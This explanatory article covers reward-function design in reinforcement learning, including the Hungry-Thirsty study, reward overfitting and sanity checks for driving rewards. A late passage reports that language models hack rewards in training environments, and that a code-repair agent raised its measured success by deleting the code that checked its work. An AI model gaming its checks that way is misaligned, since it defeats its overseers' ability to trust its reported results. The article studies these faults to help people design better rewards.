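# Designing reward functions with domain experts in reinforcement learning

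## What is a reward function, and who decides what goes into it?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience to act in ways that earn it as much numerical reward as possible. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* lists Go, chess, the cooling of data centres and the fine-tuning of language models among the method's successes. In each case, someone first had to write a formula for what counts as doing well.

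In applied work, two people usually share the job of designing the reward function. The practitioner writes or chooses the function and trains the agent, but may not know which of two behaviours is better. The domain expert, such as a physician or a racing driver, knows what good behaviour in the task looks like but often can't write a formula for it, and may not know any reinforcement learning.

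### From rewards to a return

At each step, the agent is in some state and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the reward function returns a number. In chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and one possible reward is 1 for winning and 0 at every other moment. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run.

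The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over a trajectory with later rewards weighted down:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here τ is the trajectory, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually a number between 0 and 1. A low γ makes the agent give less weight to later rewards. Tasks with a definite end don't need discounting, so γ can be set to 1.

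Take two invented trajectories of three steps each.

| Trajectory | Rewards | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 5 | 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05 | 1 + 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 2.25 |
| B | 2, 2, 0 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0 = 3.80 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 3.00 |

Trajectory A is better with a discount factor of 0.9 and trajectory B is better with 0.5, although the rewards are the same in both columns. Which behaviour is best therefore depends on both the reward function and the discount factor, so whoever picks the discount factor is also deciding what the agent should learn to do.

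When chance plays a part, one policy can produce many trajectories. The agent then maximises the expected return, which is the average return over those trajectories, weighted by how likely each one is. The field's working assumption, called the reward hypothesis, is that any goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that the hypothesis does not solve the practical problem of designing the right reward.

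### Agreement with the expert's ranking

A reward function and a discount factor determine the return of every trajectory, so together they rank trajectories by return. The domain expert also has a ranking of trajectories, and reward alignment is the extent to which the two rankings agree.

Knox gives an example from driving. One car stays parked for five steps and receives 0 each time. Another receives +1 for progress on each of four steps, then crashes and receives -1. The totals are 0 and +3, so under this reward the crash ranks above staying parked. Each number looks sensible on its own, since progress is good and crashing is bad, and the fault appears only when the numbers are added up.

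Such faults are harder to spot when outcomes are uncertain. In another version of the example, which Muslimani and colleagues (2025) work through, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. That order is uncontroversial. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is higher than the return for staying parked, although most people would rather leave the car parked. A reward function can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still misrank policies whose outcomes are uncertain.

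Definitions of alignment differ in strictness. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) treat it as a matter of degree, so it can be scored. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, for example, measures how closely the reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with the human's. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) also defines a yes-or-no version, in which a reward is human-aligned if, for every pair of trajectories the human has compared, the preferred one has the higher return. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) likewise requires the reward to follow a given preference ordering. The strict version is easy to check, but the result depends on which pairs were compared, so a reward that passes on fifty pairs can fail when another is added.

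All of this assumes, as Knox says openly, that the expert has a ranking of runs for the reward function to match. That may be only loosely true. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty of reward design to users having only an implicit understanding of what they want. An expert can often say which of two runs was better without having a complete ranking in mind.

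### Alignment, speed of learning and the task metric

Alignment is a property of the reward and the discount factor, and it exists before any agent is trained. It is separate from how fast an agent learns from the reward and how well the trained agent performs.

Knox asks for a reward that will make an agent in a small grid maze reach a goal cell in the least time, with no discounting. A reward of −1 per step until the goal works because the return is then the negative of the time taken. A reward of 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other move would guide the agent from the first step, but it would make never arriving the best policy. The agent receives 1 each time it steps away from the goal and back again, and it can repeat this forever, whereas arriving would end the rewards.

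The reverse is just as common, where a reward expresses the task perfectly but gives the agent almost nothing to learn from. A beginner chess agent that earns 1 for a win and 0 otherwise may play a great many games against a strong opponent before it earns any reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two demands on a reward that often conflict, efficient learning and final behaviour that fits the designer's intentions.

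The task metric measures the success people care about, such as games won or hours a patient spends in good health, and is distinct from the reward used in training. An agent may score poorly on this metric for at least two reasons. The reward may rank behaviour wrongly, so that the agent learns the wrong thing, or the reward may be fine but the algorithm failed to find the behaviour with the highest return. Rewriting the reward is the right fix only in the first case. A good score can also mislead, since an agent may do well under a faulty reward only because it has not yet found the loophole.

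Two reward functions can share an optimal policy and still rank suboptimal trajectories differently. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) argue that this matters when an agent is still learning after it is deployed, because people are then affected by its early mistakes as well as its final behaviour.

### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

A sparse reward gives feedback only at rare events such as success, while a dense reward gives feedback at most steps. Booth, Knox and colleagues note in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that rewards that match the task metric exactly are often sparse. Practitioners rarely train on them because current algorithms struggle to learn from infrequent signals. When a single reward arrives after two hundred actions, the agent has to work out which actions led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and dense rewards ease it.

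A dense reward can still be aligned, as the maze reward of −1 per step is. Problems arise when the additional rewards favor a particular way of doing the task. Knox's rule is "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

Reward shaping breaks that rule on purpose. It means adding reward terms to speed up learning, and it can change which behaviour is optimal, as the payment for moves towards the goal did in the maze. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this sort to shaping terms that lack a particular form. Terms that do have the form make up potential-based shaping:

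$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The practitioner chooses a potential Φ, which gives each state s a number as a rough guess at how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, it receives the original reward r plus the discounted potential of s′ minus the potential of s.

In the maze, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, again without discounting. A move from three cells away to two adds (−2) − (−3) = +1, and the move back adds (−3) − (−2) = −1. The agent still gets its hint at every step, but walking back and forth now earns nothing extra, and the optimal policy is the same as before. Knox warns that practitioners often overlook the assumptions behind this guarantee. He advises writing an aligned reward without shaping first, then adding a separate shaping function if learning is too slow, so that it stays clear which numbers define the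 task and which are only there to speed up learning.

### Dividing the work: the case of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to control their blood glucose. Too much insulin drives glucose too low, which quickly becomes dangerous, and too little leaves it too high. Several research groups have trained agents to recommend doses or other actions, and each group needed a reward function.

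*GUIDE* (2026) uses such a reward. At each decision, the program predicts the patient's glucose at five-minute intervals over the next hour and adds up a reward for each of the twelve predictions. The reward is highest inside the target range, falls linearly towards both edges, and becomes a penalty outside them. Other terms cover factors such as the time since the last meal or insulin dose, and each has upper and lower bounds so that the agent cannot exploit it.

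Some of these choices are clinical and some are technical. A clinician should decide where the target range lies. The practitioner should set the bounds that stop an agent from exploiting a term, and few clinicians would think to ask for them. Other numbers need both people. The reward in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose because the acute danger is greater. Any clinician would agree that it should, but the size of the difference is harder to choose. Suppose the practitioner sets a penalty of 5 for a low reading and 1 for a high one, with a reading every five minutes. The agent will then treat five minutes of low glucose as exactly as bad as twenty-five minutes of high glucose. The practitioner has no way of knowing whether that is right, and the clinician may well know, but only if someone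 asks the question in minutes instead of weights.

The same work adds a penalty for intervening too often, since constant corrections burden the patient. It compares the accumulated reward and penalties with measures clinicians already use, such as the share of time glucose stays in range. The task metric therefore comes from medicine and serves as an outside check on the formula.

Patients have expertise of their own. Emerson, James and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* that insulin-dosing agents had done well on simulated patients but could not use what patients know and prefer. In their system, annotations on past records mark how closely the data reflect the outcomes a patient wants, and the program learns a reward from those annotations. "The domain expert" may therefore be several people who want somewhat different things. There is also no universally accepted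 formulation of the reward for type 1 diabetes, according to *GUIDE*.

The practitioner makes the final decision about what the reward function contains, and the expert's preferences are the standard for judging it. Many of the function's weights may get their values without anyone consciously deciding what they should be.

### A running example: Hungry-Thirsty

For a close study of where reward design goes wrong, researchers have used a toy task called Hungry-Thirsty, because insulin dosing is too complicated. Booth and colleagues adapted the task from a 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto.

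The agent moves around a small grid, 4 × 4 cells in one version and 6 × 6 in another, where walls block some moves. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move one cell north, south, east or west, eat, or drink. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. The agent becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

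The task metric is the number of timesteps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent goes to the water and drinks when thirsty, and otherwise goes to the food and eats.

A reward function for this task is just four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] copies the task metric, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Booth and colleagues call it sparse because an untrained agent receives only zeros until it happens to eat at the right place while not thirsty. Many algorithms learn faster with shaping, such as a penalty for hunger or a small reward for having drunk.

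For a version of the task without a time limit, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best-performing reward function was [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5]. The first two numbers penalise a hungry agent slightly more when it is also thirsty, which mildly pushes it towards the water. The last two give a fed but thirsty agent twice the reward of one that is fed and not thirsty. The agent cannot exploit this, because it cannot eat while thirsty and so is hungry again one step later. Someone rating how pleasant each of the four conditions is would not choose these numbers.

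Other sets of numbers look reasonable but fail. If b is at least as large as both c and d, so that being hungry but not thirsty is rewarded at least as much as being fed, the best policy is to walk to the water and keep drinking. The agent then never eats and scores zero on the task metric. That mistake is easy to foresee, but experienced practitioners often make subtler ones, even with only four numbers to choose.

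## How often do experienced practitioners write rewards that miss the task?

The best evidence comes from Booth and colleagues, who combined a survey, an observed design exercise and a large set of training experiments. In the exercise, 16 of 30 people with reinforcement learning experience submitted a reward for the Hungry-Thirsty task that failed when food and water were far apart. The survey of how practitioners arrive at a reward helps explain how this happens.

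### Design by trial and error

The 24 survey respondents worked in the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies or at two American research universities, and all had designed a reward function within the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error on their most recent one. They proposed a reward, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and changed the reward. The groups behind eight papers on autonomous driving told Knox and his co-authors that they had worked the same way.

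Eighteen respondents judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, and fifteen plotted some measure of performance. Only two scored example trajectories, although that was the one listed method that needs no training run.

Seven respondents had changed a reward because the agent exploited a loophole, and thirteen because learning had stalled at an unsatisfactory level. Practitioners fix both problems by editing the same function, so someone who only wants faster learning can change the task without noticing.

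### An hour with four numbers

For the observed exercise, Booth and colleagues recruited one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, five research master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. They received $40 for a one-hour session, and the ten whose agents performed best earned another $10.

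Participants chose the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its hyperparameters, such as the discount factor and the learning rate (how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). They had to train at least three agents. During training, they could see a plot of the task metric, a plot of the return under their own reward, and a map of where the agent spent its time. They talked aloud as they worked, and after 55 minutes they submitted their best configuration. The first 12 people used the 6 × 6 grid and struggled, so the researchers gave the other 18 the 4 × 4 grid.

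A trained agent can fail because of its algorithm, so the researchers also tested the submitted rewards with value iteration. This procedure uses the complete rules of the task to estimate how much future reward each state offers, and repeats the calculation until the estimates settle. The estimates then determine the best action in each state. The researchers computed one policy from the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1] with a discount factor of 0.99, and another from the participant's reward and discount factor. They ran each policy for 100 test episodes. If both policies averaged the same number of steps without hunger, they counted the participant's reward as valid for that layout.

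| Food and water | 6 × 6 grid | 4 × 4 grid | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| In adjacent corners (5 or 3 steps apart) | 10 of 12 valid | 15 of 18 valid | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| As far apart as possible (16 or 9 steps) | 4 of 12 valid | 10 of 18 valid | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Participants had to write a reward that works in every layout, so the second row is the relevant one. The notebook placed food and water at random for each new agent. A participant who got easy layouts could therefore see an agent succeed and submit a reward that fails in other layouts.

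The 53% failure rate is imprecise because it comes from only 30 people. Even if they were a random sample of similar people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. The test also marks each reward only as a pass or a fail, so the figure doesn't show how badly each reward failed.

Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although copying the task metric would have given them a valid one and every available algorithm could learn from the sparse reward. The bonus may have encouraged shaping because it depended on cumulative performance, which is higher when an agent learns sooner.

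### Rating states instead of adding up rewards

Participant P25 explained each reward value aloud. P25 gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being both, as the worst. P25 thought being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger, so the agent got 0.3 when it was hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 when it was thirsty but not hungry. The optimal policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever.

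The numbers fairly reflect how P25 rated the four conditions, but the agent's return also depends on how long it spends in each one. To roughly estimate this effect, we can assume that thirst returns exactly ten steps after each drink, which is the average delay, and count every fed step as 1.0, which favors eating. We also ignore discounting and the 200-step limit.

| Behaviour | Steps hungry, not thirsty (0.3 each) | Steps fed (1.0 each) | Steps hungry and thirsty (−1.0 each) | Average reward per step |
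|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water and drink | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 / 11 = 0.18 |
| Go back and forth, food 9 steps away | 10 | 1 | 9 | −5.0 / 20 = −0.25 |
| Go back and forth, food 3 steps away | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5.2 / 14 = 0.37 |

When food is nine steps away, the agent walks there, eats once, becomes thirsty and walks back, losing 1 per step. Staying at the water instead earns a little on most steps. When food is three steps away, the agent gets seven meals per trip, and eating earns more than staying. If thirst comes at random instead and the agent turns back as soon as it is thirsty, the average reward is about −0.08 for the nine-step trip and 0.32 for the three-step trip, and the order stays the same. Under the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1], by contrast, an agent that only drinks averages 0, and any trip that includes a meal does better.

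Most participants reasoned as P25 did. Booth and colleagues coded the session transcripts and found that 83% rated how good each state was, while 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate or that how often the agent visits a state matters. Participants chose some values with even less reasoning. P28 reasoned about three of the conditions and gave the fed but thirsty one "some arbitrary small value".

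The researchers conclude that overlooking how rewards accumulate was the main cause of invalid rewards. They base this on what participants said while working, because the study had no comparison group that received different instructions. Rating states doesn't always lead to an invalid reward. If 83% of participants rated states and 47% submitted valid rewards, at least 30% must have done both. Being aware of the problem didn't guarantee a good result either. P23 warned that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would collect it at the water instead of looking for food, but P23's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], has this fault when food and water are in opposite corners.

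P25 also made the more specific mistake of valuing freedom from thirst for its own sake, when drinking matters in this task only because it makes eating possible. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this error mathematically in a world of three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward, then returns to the common state for a long wait.

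Suppose the goal is worth 20, the wait averages 100 steps, and the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 as encouragement. An agent that stays there earns 1 per step, while one that completes the cycle earns 21 in about 102 steps, or roughly 0.2 per step. Staying in the intermediate state is therefore the best policy under the mistaken reward, even though it is the worst under the true reward.

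Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this small example, but they identify two conditions that make the error dangerous in general: the agent can rarely return to truly rewarding states, and it can often return to a state that is useful but gives little reward in itself. Distant food and nearby water fit both conditions. These conditions also explain why rewarding a means is sometimes harmless. The reward Singh, Lewis and Barto found best also encourages drinking, but a hungry agent still loses reward by waiting at the water, so it has no reason to stay.

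### Overfitting a reward to an algorithm

A valid reward can still be a poor choice for a particular learner, and a reward that suits one learner may suit no other. Booth and colleagues define this problem, reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data closely and does worse on new data. They use the term "learning context" for a combination of algorithm, hyperparameters and environment. Let M be the task metric, D₁ the contexts in which the practitioner tested the reward, and D the wider range in which it might be used. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some alternative r₂ exists for which

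$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D_1}}[M(\tau)] > \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D_1}}[M(\tau)]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_1,D}}[M(\tau)] < \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r_2,D}}[M(\tau)]$$

Here π with the subscripts r and D is the policy trained on reward r in contexts D, and E is the average over its trajectories. In words, r₁ performs better than r₂ where the practitioner tested it but worse overall.

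To measure how common this could be, the researchers let each of the four Hungry-Thirsty numbers take one of nine values between −1 and 1. They removed the rewards that obviously favour endless drinking, which left 5,196. They trained agents on each reward with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. They used three discount factors and two learning rates, and trained ten agents per reward in each setting. The score was the number of steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes, so it reflected speed of learning as well as final behaviour.

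They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. Because these take minutes to train, the comparison used only 107 rewards, all written by participants and valid in the easy layouts.

For each pair of settings, the researchers ranked the rewards by score and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

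| Settings compared | Number of rewards | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
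| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a tau-b of 0.12 means that two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of this disagreement has causes other than overfitting. The discount factor is part of the task definition, so the first three rows reflect both overfitting and a change in the task. The learning-rate row doesn't have that problem, and its value is still only 0.11. Noise also contributes, because the average over ten agents per reward is uncertain, and rewards with similar scores will swap ranks by chance.

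Noise cannot explain the largest differences, because the researchers retrained those cases with 1,000 new agents per setting. The reward [−1.0, −1.0, −1.0, 0.1] produced an average of about 6 fed steps per 200-step episode at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] did better at the higher discount factor, averaging about 50 fed steps at 0.99 and 5 at 0.5. Both rewards look sensible, but a practitioner who tried only one discount factor would have kept one and rejected the other.

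Some rewards hold up better than others. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], gave about 49 fed steps per episode. At discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5 it gave about 54 and 50, at least as many as the reward that had originally ranked first. It is a rescaled copy of the task metric, with one value for hungry and another for fed. The unscaled copy, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. But at the higher learning rate, the rescaled copy gave only about 27 fed steps, while a different reward gave 38.

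### Did the participants overfit?

The participants' own sessions were harder to assess, because people often changed the reward, the algorithm and the hyperparameters together. Participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. For the 22 who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of their rewards with DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if a discarded reward beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes under at least one algorithm. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) met that criterion.

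In an extreme case, P20 submitted a reward of [−5, 15, 5, 100], which produced about 0.2 fed steps per episode with DDQN. An early attempt of [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] had produced about 28 with the same algorithm.

The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. The threshold amounts to four fed steps per episode, and a discarded reward had to outperform the submitted one under only one algorithm. The criterion also omits half of the formal definition because it doesn't check whether the submitted reward was better in the setting the participant used. A stricter version, which averages performance over all three algorithms, gives 11 of 24 participants, or 46%. Under either criterion, many participants tried and discarded a reward that would have worked more widely.

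A single successful training run is evidence only about the reward and algorithm in combination. If a research team tunes its reward while using a new algorithm, then removes one component of the algorithm and sees performance fall, the component may be useful, or the reward may have been fitted to the version that included it.

The problem also occurs outside grid worlds. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) reports that the best reward weights and the best hyperparameters depended on each other in tasks such as Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The dependence was strong for the weight on distance and weaker for the weights on velocity. Searching for both together matched or beat searching for either alone. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that medical studies treat sensitivity to the reward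 as a primary analysis. If small changes in the reward lead to very different treatment policies, the specification has a problem that picking the best-scoring version doesn't solve.

### How far the findings carry over

The observed study covered one toy task, and all but one of its participants were students. An engineer who has spent years on one system might do better than a student who has an hour. But the participants had only four numbers to choose and could watch the true task metric as they worked, and practitioners outside the laboratory seldom have either advantage. A later study of 11 practitioners by Muslimani and colleagues (2025) also used Hungry-Thirsty, so it can't show whether the error rate is similar on other tasks.

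More recent work finds the same kinds of fault in serious projects but gives no comparable rate. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines the rewards supplied with established robotics benchmarks. In HumanoidBench's simulated walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward. The two raters, both authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. A walking reward that an agent can earn by rocking in place misses the task, even though benchmark designers may care more about comparing algorithms than about natural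 movement.

Companies that train language models now face this problem on a large scale. They build "environments", each with tasks and an automatic grader whose score serves as the reward. Barber and Denain's article for the research group Epoch AI draws on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories. The interviewees consistently said that the most important mark of quality is resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations", so trial and error is still the normal method even among professionals.

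*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their environments before training began but still had to merge 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of the fixes were for broken tasks rather than faulty rewards. Other tasks let the agent find the answer, as when a repository's version history contained the fix that the agent was supposed to write.

In cases like these, the measure of success may be as faulty as the reward. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) describes an agent whose measured success rate rose to 65% with longer training because it removed the code that checked its work. Its developers had to look at what the agent was doing to discover this. Booth and colleagues, by contrast, could count invalid rewards because agents couldn't tamper with their task metric.

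## How can a reward function be checked, and what does each check miss?

### Reading the formula

Reading the formula is the simplest check, since it needs no simulator or training run. In Hungry-Thirsty, this is enough to catch a reward function that gives at least as much reward for being hungry as for being fed. But the reader also has to work out how often the agent will collect each reward.

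Small terms in a reward function are easy to overlook, but a term's size is a poor guide to its effect. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight reward for something that is only a means to the goal can cause severe misalignment. Comparing the numerical values of two reward functions can also mislead. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that multiplying every reward by a large positive constant changes a reward function's values greatly but not how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its own negative, even though the negative reverses the ranking of policies.

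Adding a constant to the reward at every step, unlike multiplying, often changes which policies are best. According to Knox, the best policies are sure to stay the same only if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Every Hungry-Thirsty episode lasts 200 steps, so adding 1 to all four reward values doesn't change the best policies. In the maze, adding 2 to the reward of −1 per step gives +1 per step, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

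Checking only the reward formula can miss changes the algorithm makes to rewards before learning from them. For example, it may clip them to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision and a reward of 1 for arriving end up the same size.

Knox also recommends checking the discount factor γ by calculating how many steps ahead a reward must be before it keeps only a tenth of its value, which is log 0.1 / log γ. With ten steps per second, as is common in driving research, this is 2.2 seconds for γ = 0.9, 23 seconds for 0.99 and nearly four minutes for 0.999. At γ = 0.9 and 60 km/h, a collision about 36 metres ahead has a tenth of its full weight. Many algorithms use a low discount factor internally to keep learning stable, and Knox warns against confusing that discount factor with the one that defines the task.

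Reading a reward function works best when the return has a plain meaning. The maze reward of −1 per step gives it one, and so does a reward of 1 for a win, which makes the expected return equal to the probability of winning. A weighted sum of speed, steering angle and lane position has no such meaning. A reward that a neural network has learned from data may be too complicated to read.

### Training a policy and watching it

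Most practitioners check a reward function by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does, which researchers call the rollout method. This requires a simulator or a safe place for the agent to practise, computing time, and someone who can judge the behaviour, often from video. The method's main advantage is that the agent may find a loophole nobody had thought of.

A poor result may come from the algorithm rather than the reward, and a good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains that a bad reward looks good if its faults don't affect the best policy in the test environment. Suppose the user ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so the error doesn't show. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst state.

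In one experiment, whether a learned reward looked good depended on which policy the researchers tested. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward and a policy together from expert behaviour. Two versions of the method produced policies that scored −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained from scratch on the same two learned rewards scored −27 and −31.

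Published results can leave the cause of bad behaviour unclear. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, closely examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards and found that only three reported the return. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a car often crashes because it failed to maximise its reward or because maximising that reward leads to crashes.

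Knox and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether unwanted behaviour seen in a run comes from the reward or the algorithm. The practitioner changes the run as little as possible to remove the behaviour, then computes the return of both versions. If the original version has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. Otherwise, the algorithm is the more likely cause.

Repeated training and editing can also lead to reward overfitting. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that testing an experimental policy in the real world is often unacceptable in driving or medicine.

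### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks that don't depend on any particular algorithm, and most of them need no training run. They applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They reconstructed the reward in detail for ten of these papers, usually by writing to the researchers. A reward that fails any of the first four checks in the table has a fault, while failing one of the last four is a warning.

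| Check | Sign of trouble | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers shaped the reward, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference mismatch | People agree that one run is better, but it has the lower return | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
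| Undesired risk tolerance | A gamble has the higher expected return at a failure rate people would reject | Both of the remaining rewards failed |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents show an unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases and one mild one |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms cover the same outcome, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
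| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | All 8 groups that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the step length or the conditions that end a run | 9 of 10 papers |

The shaping terms mostly encode sensible driving habits, but each habit is wrong in some situations. One reward penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Another rewards a racing car for staying in the middle of the track, and its designers acknowledged that their cars missed the best racing line as a result (the mild loophole in the table). None of the eight closely examined papers with shaping separated the shaping terms from the true reward.

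The preference check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It deducts 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for being entirely in the wrong lane. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes at 60 km/h after 500 metres gets about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, while the parked car gets 0.

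Comparing uncertain outcomes can reveal subtler faults. When Knox and colleagues tried to write their own term for progress, they first thought of rewarding the fraction of the route completed. Under that term, a taxi that always stops halfway has the same expected reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but the researchers would much rather use the second taxi.

These checks catch only the faults that someone thinks to test for. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It says that searching by hand for unintentionally rewarded behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and suggests that programs that generate critical traffic scenarios could be a first step towards automating the search. That is a fair objection to searching for loopholes by hand, but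 comparing the rewards for a crash and a parked car takes only a few lines of arithmetic, and seven of nine published reward functions still failed that check.

Knox and MacGlashan's *How to Specify Reinforcement Learning Objectives* (2024) also describes ways to find misalignment and its common causes. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) classify its test as one that needs human preferences but no correct reward. They criticize the test for giving only a yes-or-no answer.

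### At what crash rate does staying parked become better?

The risk-tolerance check measures how much danger a reward makes worthwhile. It uses three runs that people rank without difficulty: a successful drive, staying parked, and a crash. If a drive succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in the crash, then at some value of p, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

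$$p = \frac{G(\text{parked}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{success}) - G(\text{crash})}$$

This value is the indifference point. Above it, the agent earns more by driving. Below it, the agent should stay where it is.

Knox and colleagues worked this out for a reward for crossing intersections that Isele and colleagues published in 2018. It gives −0.01 for every 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. The calculation assumes that a successful crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car waits until the 20-second time limit.

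| Run | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Cross safely | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Stay parked | 100 × (−0.01) | −1.0 |
| Crash halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |

The indifference point is therefore (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835. Under this reward, driving is better than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its crossings, or about one in six.

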